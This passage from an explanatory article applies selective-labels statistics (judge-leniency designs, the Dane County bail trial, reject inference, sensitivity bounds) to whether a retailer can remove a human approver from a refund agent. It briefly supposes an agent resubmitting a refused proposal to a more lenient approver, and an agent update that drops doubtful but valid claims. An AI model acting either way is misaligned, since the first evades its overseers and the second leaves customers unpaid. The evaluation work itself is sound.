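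Arnold and colleagues also tested the method on a quantity they could check. They used recorded characteristics to predict misconduct for every defendant, including those who were jailed, then checked whether extrapolating from the released defendants recovered the average prediction for everyone. It came close, although the margin of error around the local linear estimate narrowly missed the true average for white defendants. The retailer could run the same test on the refund amount, which its log records for every proposal. A failure would be a clear warning, but a pass would be weaker evidence because the recorded amount may follow a smooth line even if the things only an approver knows do not.

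Their conclusion about discrimination holds even if the estimated rate is somewhat wrong. They attributed 62 per cent of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants to unequal treatment of equally risky people. With the white rate at 34.6 per cent, that share would fall to zero only if the Black rate were 51.6 per cent, far above the estimate from any of the three fits. A manager deciding whether to remove an approver needs a more precise estimate, because an agent may be acceptable with a standalone error rate of 1 per cent but not 3 per cent.

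### Three approvers and a straight line

Take three approvers who receive refund proposals at random. For simplicity, a rewritten proposal counts as refused.

| Approver | Proposals approved | Harm, share of all proposals | Worst-case range for the standalone error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 80% | 0.4% | 0.4 to 20.4% |
| Middle | 90% | 0.9% | 0.9 to 10.9% |
| Lenient | 96% | 1.2% | 1.2 to 5.2% |

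The harm figures lie exactly on a straight line that rises by 0.05 points for each extra point of approval. Extending the line to full approval gives a standalone error rate of 1.4 per cent. Arnold and colleagues' version, which plots harm among approved cases only, gives about 1.45 per cent for the same approvers. But the worst-case range runs from 1.2 to 5.2 per cent, so the 1.4 per cent estimate is very near the range's most optimistic end.

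The reason is that extending the line means assuming the last proposals are harmful at the same rate as the earlier ones. If stricter approvers refuse everything that more lenient ones refuse, then moving from the strict approver to the middle one adds 10 per cent of proposals and 0.5 points of harm, so 1 in 20 of the added proposals was harmful. The next 6 per cent had the same harm rate. At that rate, the final 4 per cent would add 0.2 points. But even the lenient approver refused these proposals, and if approvers refuse the most suspicious refunds first, they are the worst of all. If half of them were harmful, the standalone error rate would be 3.2 per cent.

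The line is also wrong at lower approval rates, as the retailer can see without new data. It predicts no harm at 72 per cent approval and a negative amount below that. The 80 per cent of proposals that the strict approver approved had a harm rate of 1 in 200, a tenth of the rate among the proposals added later. The true curve must therefore get steeper somewhere between zero and 80 per cent approval, and the retailer has no evidence from the log that it stops getting steeper at 96 per cent.

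Chance adds to the uncertainty. If each approver had reviewed 1,000 proposals, the harm figures would be based on 4, 9 and 12 refunds. The 95 per cent margin of error around the 1.4 per cent figure would be about 0.7 percentage points either way. That margin doesn't include the uncertainty about whether the line is straight.

Approvers may also differ in skill, which can make it impossible to rank them on a single scale from lenient to strict. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* gives an example of two judges deciding whether people were negligent. The more skilled judge finds 95 per cent of negligent people and 5 per cent of careful people liable, while the less skilled judge finds 55 per cent and 45 per cent liable. The more skilled judge is harsher overall, finding liability in 59 per cent of cases against 51 per cent, but is much gentler with careful people.

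The same can happen with refunds. A skilled approver might pass 96 per cent of proposals, with harm from 0.4 per cent of all proposals received, while a poor one passes 80 per cent, with harm from 0.9 per cent. A line through these two points slopes down and gives 0.275 per cent at full approval. That is impossible, because the poor approver's decisions already led to harm from 0.9 per cent of a random sample of proposals, and approving the rest could not reduce that figure.

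### When the error rate can be pinned down

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (conference version, 2025) explains what can be learned from the decisions of several decision-makers. It treats the choice of approver as an *instrumental variable*, something that changes the decision but has no other connection with the outcome. This requires that approvers decide differently, that the choice of approver is random among cases alike in the recorded data, and that the approver affects what the log records only through the decision. Even when these conditions hold, the data usually give a range of possible answers, not a single one.

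The range is easy to calculate. Each approver's record gives worst-case bounds for the same error rate, because each sees a random sample of the same proposals. The true rate must lie within all of them at once:

lower bound = the highest harm rate of any approver

upper bound = the lowest sum of harm rate and refusal rate of any approver

The paper proves that no method can narrow this range without a further assumption. If the three approvers had equal workloads and the retailer pooled their records, the range would be 0.8 to 12.2 per cent. Keeping the records separate, which only requires a name beside each decision, narrows it to 1.2 to 5.2 per cent. Both ends of that range come from the lenient approver's records, and her two colleagues' records don't narrow it further. A stricter approver can narrow the range in two ways. She raises the lower bound if she lets through more harm than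 the lenient approver, and she lowers the upper bound if she passes more harmless proposals, even though she refuses more overall. For example, an approver who passed 95 per cent of proposals, with harm in 0.1 per cent, would lower the upper bound to 5.1 per cent.

The same theorem lets the retailer use outside knowledge. If the retailer could show that no kind of refund is harmful more than half the time, even given everything the approver knew, the upper bound would fall from 5.2 to 3.2 per cent.

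For an exact figure, the paper gives a formula. Let Z be a number that identifies the approver, such as her approval rate. Then

standalone error rate = Cov(S × Y(1), Z) / Cov(S, Z),

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. The formula divides the rise in harm between strict and lenient approvers by the rise in approvals. For the three approvers it gives 5.0 per cent, against 1.4 from the straight line. For 5.0 per cent to be right, 95 per cent of the proposals that the lenient approver refused would have to be harmful.

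Both answers come from the same three pairs of numbers, but the two methods make different assumptions about the unobserved outcomes. The straight line treats the proposals on which approvers disagree as typical of those that everyone refuses, while the formula treats them as typical of all proposals. More precisely, the formula is correct if and only if the effect of a more lenient approver on a proposal's chance of approval is uncorrelated, across proposals, with the risk of harm.

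The paper describes three situations in which this holds. In the first, the log records everything that helps predict harm. In the second, the unrecorded factors that influence approvers are independent of the unrecorded factors that cause harm, as when approvers differ only in mood. But in either case, outcomes are missing at random among similar proposals, so the retailer could compare similar proposals and wouldn't need several approvers.

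Having several approvers adds something only in the third situation. There, a more lenient approver raises the chance of approval by the same number of percentage points for every proposal in a recorded category, from plainly valid refunds to obvious frauds. If two approvers accept 80 and 96 per cent of proposals, and no categories separate the proposals, the difference is 16 points for every proposal. Since no chance can exceed 100 per cent, the strict approver must be refusing at least 16 per cent of even the plainest valid refunds, which few retailers would believe of their staff. The paper calls the general assumption very strong and often implausible.

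The range may be a better guide than the exact formula, even when the formula's assumption is true. The paper's experiment used 10,459 loan applications with known repayment outcomes. Ten simulated loan officers approved or refused the applications, and the outcomes of the refused ones were hidden. Classifiers trained using the range predicted repayment more accurately than those trained using the formula, even on data built to satisfy the formula's assumption. This is probably because the formula divides one estimate by another. When approvers have nearly the same approval rate, the denominator is close to zero, so small errors in the estimates become large errors in the result.

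Having several approvers also doesn't help where they all agree, as they do on refunds of over £500 to new accounts, which nobody ever approves. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* proposes using a consistent verdict as the missing outcome when there is reason to think it comes from expertise. For the retailer, this would mean counting those refunds as harmful, which moves the estimate towards the top of the range. If they made up 3 of the 4 per cent that the lenient approver refused, the standalone error rate would be between 4.2 and 5.2 per cent.

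Sometimes a manager only needs to know which of two rules is better, which can be easier to establish than either rule's error rate. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* studies the frontier, meaning the best combinations of accuracy and fairness that any algorithm could achieve for two groups of people. It tests whether an existing algorithm could be on the frontier for at least one possible set of missing outcomes. If not, it constructs a replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. These results measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by how equally the groups receive each decision. To locate the frontier itself, the paper assumes that outcomes are missing at random and that every kind of case had some chance of being observed.

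The retailer can compare two automatic gates in the same way. If both would pass exactly the same refused proposals, the missing outcomes affect both equally, and the retailer can tell from the log which gate lets through less harm. It can't decide this way whether to keep the approver, because that choice changes only what happens to the proposals she refused.

### Why an approval queue is not a court rota

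All these comparisons work only if lenient and strict approvers see similar proposals. In New York, judges rotate through day and night shifts, defendants usually appear soon after arrest, and a coordinator spreads cases evenly across open courtrooms. Arnold and colleagues argue that police, lawyers and defendants could hardly predict which judge would hear a case. They also found little sign that defendants' recorded characteristics were related to their judge's leniency within the same court and period.

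Approval queues often don't assign proposals at random. A company may send large refunds to its most cautious approver, or let staff choose from a shared list, where someone in a hurry picks the easy ones. If the lenient approver gets the safer proposals, her record makes the agent look better than it is. The comparison can also mislead if approvers work different shifts and night-time complaints differ from daytime ones, or if the agent's underlying model changed between one approver's months and another's. The retailer can address these two problems by comparing approvers within the same shift and model version, as researchers compared judges within the same court and month, but it can't adjust for an approver's unrecorded habit of picking easy cases.

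Agents create some difficulties that courts don't have. After a refusal, an agent may rewrite the proposal and submit it again, perhaps to someone more lenient. The same refund then enters the log twice, and the second approver sees a case selected by the first refusal. Within an episode, an early decision also changes the later proposals. Even if software assigned every proposal at random, the strict approver's 80 per cent approval rate and the lenient approver's 96 per cent could differ because the two saw different mixtures of first attempts and corrected ones.

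The approver may also affect the result in ways other than approving or refusing. Arnold and colleagues think this unlikely for bail judges, who handle only one decision in a case. But someone who approves refunds might pass a doubtful one and then phone the customer or warn the accounts team. Her approvals would then look safer than the same actions taken by an agent working alone. A slow approver can make approved actions look riskier, if the facts change while a proposal waits.

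Unlike a court, the retailer controls the queue. It could assign each customer's whole complaint to a random approver and keep later proposals and resubmissions with the same person. Comparing whole complaints keeps the groups similar however much the approvers change what the agent does next. The retailer could also ask one approver to pass every refund under £20 without changes. That approver would be the supremely lenient decision-maker that New York lacked, though only for small refunds, and a thousand such refunds would cost at most £20,000.

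## The Dane County bail trial: bounding how the algorithm would do alone

A manager deciding whether to remove an approver is comparing the agent alone with the agent plus the approver. As with two automatic gates, cases that both systems would decide the same way don't affect the comparison. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Judges received an algorithm's advice on bail in a random half of cases, and the algorithm never decided a case alone.

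### Judges with and without the algorithm's advice

The algorithm, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), uses a person's age and criminal history to score three risks: missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation of either cash bail or a signature bond, which is release without a deposit. The trial ran from June 2017 to December 2019 (MDRC, 2023). The researchers have the algorithm's recommendation for every case, including those where the judge never saw it.

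Judges can make two kinds of error. A *harmful release* frees someone who then misses court or commits a crime, and *needless bail* requires a deposit from someone who would have done neither if released without one. As in New York, the records show only the harmful releases.

The records do show whether the advice changed the amount of needless bail. Because advice was assigned to cases at random, the share of people who would behave well if released should be the same in both groups, apart from sampling error. Each of these people gets either a signature bond or needless bail. If judges with advice released 3 more well-behaved people per 100 cases, they must have imposed needless bail on 3 fewer. This assumes the advice affects defendants' behaviour only through the judge's decision. It would fail if, for example, judges told defendants their scores and this made them more careful.

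Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests. Judges agreed with the algorithm in 69.9 per cent of cases when they couldn't see its recommendation and 75.5 per cent when they could. But seeing it made no statistically significant difference to either kind of error.

### What each cell reveals about the algorithm alone

An earlier version of the paper, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), gives the counts for the 948 cases in which the judge saw the recommendation.

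| Algorithm recommended | Judge chose | Cases | Behaviour if released | Role in comparing the algorithm alone with the advised judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | 543 | Known | Cancels, same decision |
| Cash bail | Release | 162 | Known | Counts, with a known result |
| Release | Cash bail | 70 | Unknown | Counts, with an unknown result |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 173 | Unknown | Cancels, same decision |

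In 173 cases, both the algorithm and the judge chose bail. An unknown number of these decisions were needless, which would be a serious problem for estimating the algorithm's error rate alone. But the number is the same for the judge, so it cancels when we subtract one error rate from the other. In the 162 cases where the judge was more lenient, the person's later behaviour shows who was right. Only the 70 cases where the algorithm would have released someone and the judge imposed bail remain unresolved.

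Let c be the cost of one needless bail relative to one harmful release. Let m be the number of the 162 who misbehaved after release, and k the unknown number of the 70 who would have done so. Then

algorithm's errors − advised judge's errors = [c × (162 − m) − m] + [k − c × (70 − k)],

with each error weighted by its cost. The records supply everything in the first bracket once someone has chosen c. The second bracket lies between −70c, if all 70 would have behaved well, and 70, if none would have.

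This example uses new crime as the outcome and sets c at 1. It assumes that 40 of the 162 committed a new crime, because the overall rate in the data was 25 per cent. The algorithm would then make between 12 and 152 more errors than the advised judge, or 1.3 to 16.0 percentage points more. Even if all 70 had been harmless, the algorithm would still have done worse, because it would have imposed needless bail on so many of the 162. The range for the difference is 14.8 points wide, while the range for the algorithm's own error rate would be 25.6 points wide, because it would also include the 173 cases.

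### How the second group narrows the range

The cases without advice put further limits on k. Chance made the two groups alike, so among people whom the algorithm would release, the share who would misbehave must be the same in both. For each group, let a be the share of all cases in which the algorithm recommended release, the judge agreed and the person misbehaved. Let b be the corresponding share in which the person behaved well, and r the share of all cases in which the algorithm recommended release. Then

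max(a with advice, a without) − a with advice ≤ k / 948

k / 948 ≤ r − a with advice − max(b with advice, b without).

Putting the smallest and largest k into the formula for the difference in errors gives the narrowest range that the data allow without further assumptions, which Ben-Michael and colleagues call *sharp bounds*. The method resembles combining the worst-case ranges of several approvers, treating the advised and unadvised judges as two approvers.

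For example, suppose that 100 of the 543 people released in line with the algorithm's advice committed a new crime, and that 115 of the 510 people whom both the unadvised judges and the algorithm would release did so. The advised and unadvised groups are nearly the same size, so the people the algorithm would release in each group must include about 115 potential offenders. Only 100 of them are among the 543, so the 70 people whom advised judges gave bail must include about 15. The lowest possible difference in errors then rises from 1.3 points to about 4.4.

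The second group narrows the range only if the advice changed whom judges released. If judges had made the same decisions with and without it, the maximum in each line would be the advised group's figure, and k could still be anything from 0 to 70. Calculating the bounds separately for each kind of case and then averaging them can narrow the range further, although smaller groups make the estimates less reliable.

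### Results for each outcome

For all three outcomes, the algorithm alone would impose substantially more needless bail than a judge working without advice. The difference in harmful releases was generally not statistically significant. The 2024 version gives results for every outcome, including how bad needless bail must be, relative to a harmful release, before the evidence favours the judge.

| Outcome | Share of cases in which it occurred | Judge alone preferred if needless bail costs at least |
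|---|---|---|
| Missing court | 18% | 1.63 times a harmful release |
| New crime | 25% | 1.78 times a harmful release |
| New violent crime | 5% | 0.35 times a harmful release |

Below these thresholds, the data don't show whether the judge or the algorithm alone does better. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried treating needless bail as anywhere from a hundredth to a hundred times as bad as a harmful release, and the algorithm alone was never preferred. The threshold for violent crime is probably so low because violent crime is rare, so nearly everyone for whom only the algorithm recommended bail would have counted as a needless case. For someone who thinks a harmful release is five times as bad as needless bail, the results are inconclusive for all three outcomes. Comparing the algorithm with the advised judge gave similar results. In both comparisons the evidence was weaker for some groups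 of defendants, including white defendants when the outcome was missing court or a new crime.

The method can also assess a decision rule that nobody used in the trial, if the rule can be run on the old cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues asked Llama 3, an open language model now well behind the best systems, to choose between bail and release using the same information as the PSA. Llama 3 would also have imposed substantially more needless bail than the judges did.

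They also looked for types of case in which a judge should follow the PSA. Their rule replaced the judge's decision only where the algorithm would do better even in the worst case. It selected a few cases with high scores on all three risks, and following the algorithm in those cases improved the worst-case error rate by only 0.4 percentage points.

These results come from interim data covering about 40 per cent of the trial's cases, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them to illustrate the method. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) summarises the separate final report on the trial. The method also judges each decision only by what would happen after release. Bail therefore counts as correct for anyone who would have offended on a signature bond, even if that person pays the deposit, goes free and offends.

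### The half of the table that an approval log lacks

For the refund agent, paying a customer corresponds to releasing a defendant.

| | Agent would pay | Agent would not pay |
|---|---|---|
| **Person pays** | Refund runs, outcome known | Outcome known, agent's decision usually missing |
| **Person refuses** | Open cell, "agent would act, approver blocked" | Cancels, but usually missing from the log |

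A typical approval log has only the left-hand column, because it records only what the agent proposes. If the agent reads a complaint and decides not to offer a refund, the approver has nothing to review. The Dane County data included the algorithm's recommendations of bail as well as release, and the clearest evidence against the algorithm came from the 162 cases where judges overruled a recommendation of bail.

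Without that cell, a log from a single approver can't show whether removing the approver would increase or reduce errors. The retailer's approver stopped 40 of 1,000 proposals, counting rewrites as blocks. If harmful refunds and needless blocks are equally bad, the agent's error rate without the approver could be anywhere from 4 percentage points lower to 4 points higher than with the approver. The range includes zero however long the log is, because the approver might have been right about every block or wrong about every block.

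The missing column also hides an agent that is too cautious. If an update made the refund agent drop every complaint that looked slightly doubtful, its approval rate would go up and the open cell would shrink, but customers with valid claims would go unpaid. To detect this, the retailer would have to log each decision not to act and have staff decide a random sample of those complaints.

The trial also made it possible to compare decisions made with and without advice, which can't be done in a queue where every case arrives with a proposal. In a county memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced that all eligible defendants in custody would have a PSA from 3 January 2020, which ended the group without advice. An approver may pass a refund just because the agent has already written it out, even though she would have refused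 it if she had read the complaint first. If she always sees the proposal, no one can detect this from the log.

The retailer could create a group without advice by having staff decide a random share of complaints without seeing the agent's decision. The agent would still record whether it would pay. This would take staff time but add no risk from unreviewed agent actions, and it would fill in both columns for those complaints. The open cell would remain, though comparing the groups might narrow the range of values it could take.

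The design best suits the first decision in each complaint, because interventions change what the agent proposes later. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests for a related reason, to reduce the risk that advice in one case would influence a judge's decision in another.

### Overriding wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

The bounds allow for any split of the 70 open cases, from all being the judge's mistakes to all being the algorithm's. A manager might reasonably expect people to intervene more often when the tool is wrong, in which case more of the blocked proposals would be harmful. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) tested this expectation using a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.

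Workers at the county's hotline decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect. From August 2016, a tool showed them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on county records. It flagged the highest-risk cases as "mandatory", which meant a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. For a time, a fault gave the tool some wrong inputs, often zeros where there should have been a history. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen, using 27,575 child records from 11,802 reports made before and after the tool was introduced.

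Workers took notice of the tool. The overall investigation rate stayed at about 45 per cent, but it rose from 58 to 71 per cent among cases that deserved a mandatory flag on the recalculated score. But workers didn't follow the tool blindly. When it showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of the cases whose true score was higher and about 30 per cent of the others. They investigated 66 per cent of all cases shown as mandatory, but only 57 per cent of those wrongly flagged because of the fault.

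So workers were more likely to override a wrong flag than a correct one, but they still followed most of the wrong ones. An override was also weak evidence that a flag was wrong. If, hypothetically, 10 per cent of all flags were wrong, only about 13 per cent of overridden flags would be wrong. Workers had other legitimate reasons not to investigate, such as what the caller had told them.

Later decisions give some support to the workers' judgement. Among investigated reports shown a score of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low and for 15 per cent of the others. But this evidence exists only for reports that workers chose to investigate, so it can't show whether they were right when they overrode a high score and didn't investigate.

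A "wrong" score in this study is one that differs from the recalculated score, which could itself be a poor prediction of what happened to the child. The later version, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), changed "erroneous" scores to "misestimated" scores in its title. Unlike many approvers, the workers could also see the correct records that the tool had misread, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed.

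Judges in Dane County had no such fault to spot. To improve on the algorithm's advice, they had to predict a defendant's behaviour better than it did, and Ben-Michael and colleagues found no statistically significant evidence that the judges overrode it correctly. A refund approver is closer to the hotline workers when the delivery record on her screen contradicts the agent's claim that a parcel never arrived. If she has to guess whether the customer is lying, her position is more like the judges', and her block is weaker evidence that the refund would have been wrong.

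## Refused loans and withdrawn treatment: estimating outcomes nobody observed

A lender needs an estimate of every applicant's chance of default, and worst-case bounds are usually too wide to help. The simplest way to get one is to build a credit score from the loans the lender granted and use it for everyone. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, call this the "known good-bad" approach. They warn that it can be highly misleading, particularly about fairness, because the lender tests the score only on approved borrowers but uses it on all applicants.

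Reject inference uses the records of people who got loans to predict how similar applicants who were refused would have repaid. Coston and colleagues list several versions. In extrapolation, the lender fits a model of default to the accepted applicants and applies it to the refused ones. In reweighing, each accepted applicant counts for more if the lender refused many people like them.

The retailer could treat its 40 interventions in the same way. Filling in the observed error rate for all 40 gives 0.625 per cent again, whatever the approver's reasons for stopping them. Matching by size of refund is a little more careful. Suppose the log looks like this:

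| Refund | Passed | Harmful among those passed | Blocked or rewritten | Predicted harmful among those stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to £100 | 900 | 3 | 10 | 0.03 |
| Over £100 | 60 | 3 | 30 | 1.5 |

Large refunds were harmful 5 per cent of the time, and the approver stopped a third of them, so the estimate rises to about 0.75 per cent. Reweighting gives the same answer. But this estimate still implies that the approver was right about only one or two of her 40 interventions.

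To check reject inference, a lender needs repayment records for people it would normally refuse. It can get them by lending to a random sample of these applicants and accepting the losses. Accurate predictions for the applicants it already accepts aren't enough, because refused applicants may behave differently.

### Verification bias and the Begg–Greenes correction

Verification bias arises in medicine when doctors judge a cheap test using only the patients who also had a definitive one. Suppose 1,000 patients have a blood test for a disease. A scan would settle the diagnosis, but doctors order it for most patients who test positive and few who test negative.

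| Blood test | Patients | Scanned | Disease found | No disease found | Estimated number with the disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 200 | 160 | 120 | 40 | 150 |
| Negative | 800 | 80 | 4 | 76 | 40 |

Among the scanned patients, the blood test was positive for 120 of the 124 who had the disease, so it seems to detect 97 per cent of cases. It was negative for only 76 of the 116 healthy patients, or 66 per cent. Both figures are distorted because the scanned group contains too many patients with positive blood tests.

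Begg and Greenes's correction takes the disease rate among scanned patients with a given blood result and applies it to everyone with that result. Three-quarters of the scanned positives had the disease, which implies 150 cases among all 200 positives. One in 20 of the scanned negatives had it, which implies 40 cases among all 800 negatives. The blood test therefore detects 150 of 190 cases, or 79 per cent, and correctly clears 760 of 810 healthy patients, or 94 per cent.

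An approver's block is like a positive blood test, and her catch rate is the share of cases the test detects. The correction requires scans of some patients who tested positive and some who tested negative, but the retailer's audit covers every refund the approver passed and none that she stopped. An investigator can fill this gap by checking a random sample of interventions. In a log of 100,000 proposals with 4,000 interventions, suppose the investigator checks 100 interventions and finds that 60 of the proposals would have done harm. The standalone error rate is then about 3.0 per cent, with a margin of error of roughly 0.4 percentage points.

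### When the approver knows something the log doesn't

Reject inference and the Begg–Greenes correction both assume that outcomes are missing at random. If X stands for everything the log records about a proposal, the assumption is

P(Y(1) = 1 | S = 0, X = x) = P(Y(1) = 1 | S = 1, X = x).

The assumption is that a refund the approver stopped was exactly as likely to be harmful as one she approved with the same recorded details. This is true by design when an investigator picks cases at random, but usually false when the approver knows her job.

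Suppose all 1,000 refunds look identical in the log and 20 of them would do harm. The approver stops 14 of the 20 because of tips from the warehouse, and 26 of the 980 harmless refunds out of caution. The log then shows 960 passed refunds, 6 of them harmful, and 40 interventions, as in the original example. But 35 per cent of the stopped refunds would have done harm, 56 times the rate among those she passed, and the standalone error rate is 2 per cent.

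Bayes' rule gives the general relationship. Let a be the share of harmful refunds that the approver passes, here 0.3, and b the share of harmless ones, here about 0.97. Then

odds of harm among passed refunds = overall odds × a / b

odds of harm among stopped refunds = overall odds × (1 − a) / (1 − b).

The two odds are equal only when a equals b, that is, when the approver is equally likely to stop a harmful refund and a harmless one with the same record. Anyone who assumes that outcomes are missing at random is therefore assuming that her decisions carry no information about harm beyond what the log records.

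*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* uses the same algebra to explain a worse failure, in which a model trained on tested patients ranks the risk of untested patients worse than chance. The model's only input is the electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Some forms of acute coronary syndrome (a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart), such as unstable angina, may not show clearly on an ECG. Doctors confirm the diagnosis by threading a catheter to the heart's arteries, and they may do this for a patient with a normal ECG because of symptoms or a blood test. Among catheterised patients, a normal-looking ECG can therefore go with serious disease. The model learns this pattern, which doesn't hold among patients whom doctors saw no reason to test.

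The researchers trained three ECG models on catheterised emergency patients to predict who would get a stent or a bypass within 10 days. Given one patient who did and one who didn't, the models scored the first higher 74 to 77 per cent of the time. For untested patients, the researchers used major heart-related events within 30 days as a stand-in for missed disease. Given one untested patient who had such an event and one who didn't, the models scored the first higher only 38 to 48 per cent of the time, below the 50 per cent expected by chance.

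Some of that drop could come from measuring a different outcome, since such events have causes other than a missed diagnosis. But models trained to recognise particular types of heart attack did much better on the same patients and outcome, ranking 68 to 71 per cent of pairs correctly. The researchers trained these on records from a hospital in Chongqing, China, using one diagnosis at a time. A model trained the same way on unstable angina ranked 31 per cent correctly. Among untested patients, 34.3 per cent of the tenth with the angina model's lowest scores had a major event, against 5.7 per cent of the tenth with its highest scores.

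Reweighting doesn't necessarily help. In a simulation, weighting the tested patients using only the model's inputs left its ranking of untested patients worse than chance. Only weights based on the true probability of being tested, which also depended on information missing from those inputs, restored a useful ranking.

A refund gate trained on an approval log could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the approver allows a large refund only after phoning the customer, and the log doesn't record the calls. The large refunds that went through would be safer than large refunds in general. A gate trained on them might learn that all large refunds are that safe, and allow ones the approver would have stopped.

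### Limiting how different the refused cases can be

*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) offers a compromise between assuming outcomes are missing at random and using worst-case bounds. The analyst limits how far refused cases can differ from accepted cases with the same recorded details, then reports the range of answers this limit allows.

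Let m(x) be the harm rate among passed proposals with recorded details x, and r(x) the share of such proposals that the approver stopped. Suppose the stopped ones were at least L times and at most U times as likely to be harmful as the passed ones. The harm rate for all proposals with those details then lies between

m(x) × [1 + r(x) × (L − 1)] and m(x) × [1 + r(x) × (U − 1)].

If L and U are both 1, outcomes are missing at random and the range shrinks to a single number. If they are loose enough to allow both the case where every stopped proposal is harmless and the case where every one is harmful, the range widens to the worst-case bounds.

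For the refund agent, m is 0.625 per cent and r is 4 per cent. In the table, all refunds form one group and L is set at 1, which assumes that refunds where a human intervened were at least as risky as the refunds that ran.

| U, the most times likelier a stopped refund was to be harmful | Largest share of interventions that were warranted | Standalone error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.625% | 0.625% |
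| 2 | 1.25% | 0.625 to 0.65% |
| 16 | 10% | 0.625 to 1.0% |
| 80 | 50% | 0.625 to 2.6% |
| 160 | 100% | 0.625 to 4.6% |

Assuming that stopped refunds are at most twice as risky as approved ones gives a narrow range, but it implies that at most 1.25 per cent of the interventions were warranted, or half a refund in 40. When harm is rare among approved actions, a believable limit on this multiple has to be very large. For the warehouse tips, the true multiple was 56.

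A manager can't tell how cautious an analysis was from the limit U alone, because its effect also depends on how the analyst groups the refunds. With U at 5 and all refunds in one group, the range is 0.625 to 0.725 per cent. With small and large refunds in separate groups, as in the earlier table, the same limit gives about 0.75 to 1.37 per cent. The second range is higher because most of the interventions were large refunds, and five times their 5 per cent harm rate is a much bigger allowance than five times the average.

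### Results from an Australian bank

Rambachan and colleagues tested the method on 372,346 personal loan applications made to Commonwealth Bank of Australia between July 2017 and July 2019. About a third led to a loan, and 2.0 per cent of those loans defaulted within five months. An application went unfunded if the bank refused it or if the applicant turned down the bank's offer, perhaps because a competitor had made a better one. Which outcomes were missing therefore depended on private information held by both the bank and the applicant.

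The researchers built a credit score from funded loans and assumed that similar unfunded applications were at least as likely to default, up to a limit that they varied. When unfunded applications were as likely to default as similar funded ones (outcomes missing at random), the score gave a defaulter a higher risk than a non-defaulter 63.7 per cent of the time. When they could be up to 1.5 times as likely to default, that figure could be anywhere from 57.5 per cent, only slightly better than chance, to 70.5 per cent.

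The mean squared error, which averages the squared gap between the predicted risk and the actual outcome, was 0.143 if outcomes were missing at random. With a limit of 2, it was between 0.138 and 0.182. These levels are puzzlingly high, since predicting zero risk of default for every funded applicant would give an error of only about 0.02. The width of the range is therefore more informative than its position.

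The limit also affects who gets a loan. The researchers built a second score that used the highest default risk allowed by a limit of 2. If the bank funded only the safest third of applications, switching scores would reverse the decision on 10.1 per cent of all applications.

Rambachan and colleagues also ask how large the limit must be before a conclusion fails. Their credit score was less accurate for applicants with below-median incomes, with a mean squared error of 0.169 against 0.136 for the rest. The ranges of possible error for the two groups begin to overlap when the limit allows unfunded applications to be 1.69 times as likely to default as similar funded ones. The difference is therefore in doubt only if the multiple could be at least that large, which seems quite possible for a lender that refuses its riskiest applicants.

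For the retailer, the corresponding value is 16 if it will tolerate harm from 1 refund in 100, which is equivalent to at most 4 in 40 interventions being warranted. That value would leave a lender a comfortable margin, but an approver who stops refunds only when something looks wrong can easily exceed it.

### Using outside facts to set the limit

The log can't show which limit is right, but other records sometimes can. Rambachan and colleagues show how to use a *proxy outcome*, which is related to the missing outcome and known for everyone. For example, a lender might know whether a refused mortgage applicant defaulted on a credit card. The calculation assumes that the proxy agrees with the true outcome as often among refused cases as among accepted ones.

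The retailer might use the courier's record of customers' signatures to estimate how many interventions were warranted. Suppose this record disagrees with the audit for 5 per cent of the refunds that ran, and shows a signature for 18 of the 40 interventions, or 45 per cent. If the 5 per cent error rate also holds for the interventions, between 40 and 50 per cent of them were warranted. The standalone error rate would then be between 2.2 and 2.6 per cent, a much narrower range than in the worst case. But the record's error rate could easily differ for the interventions. If the approver passes refunds when she knows the signature was forged, the record will be more reliable among the refunds she stops.

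*Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2024) instead uses a known overall rate. The study covered 54,746 younger women in UK Biobank, a large British health database. About 51 per cent had a mammogram over the following 10 years, and 3 per cent of those who did were diagnosed with breast cancer. Published statistics suggested a rate of 2 per cent for the whole group. These rounded figures imply a rate of about 1 per cent among untested women.

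Balachandar and colleagues combine this total with a second assumption, that some recorded features affect who gets tested only through the risk of disease. In simulated data, each assumption generally made the model's estimates more precise and more accurate. The retailer has no equivalent of the cancer statistics, because the total it would need is the standalone error rate it is trying to estimate. Past fraud figures for all complaints would be a poor substitute, since an agent doesn't pick customers at random when it proposes refunds.

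### Asking doctors what would have happened

If no outside record exists, an organisation can ask experts to estimate the missing outcomes. Hospitals face a severe version of this problem with patients who remain in a coma after cardiac arrest. Families and doctors sometimes withdraw life support because recovery seems very unlikely. The patient then dies, and nobody learns whether they would have woken up. A model trained to count these deaths as failures to recover may mainly predict when life support will be withdrawn.

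*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,497 such patients at one hospital in the north-eastern United States. The hospital record gave a usable outcome for 1,068 of them. Doctors limited or withdrew treatment for another 867, and organ failure or another cardiac arrest cut short the treatment of the remaining 562.

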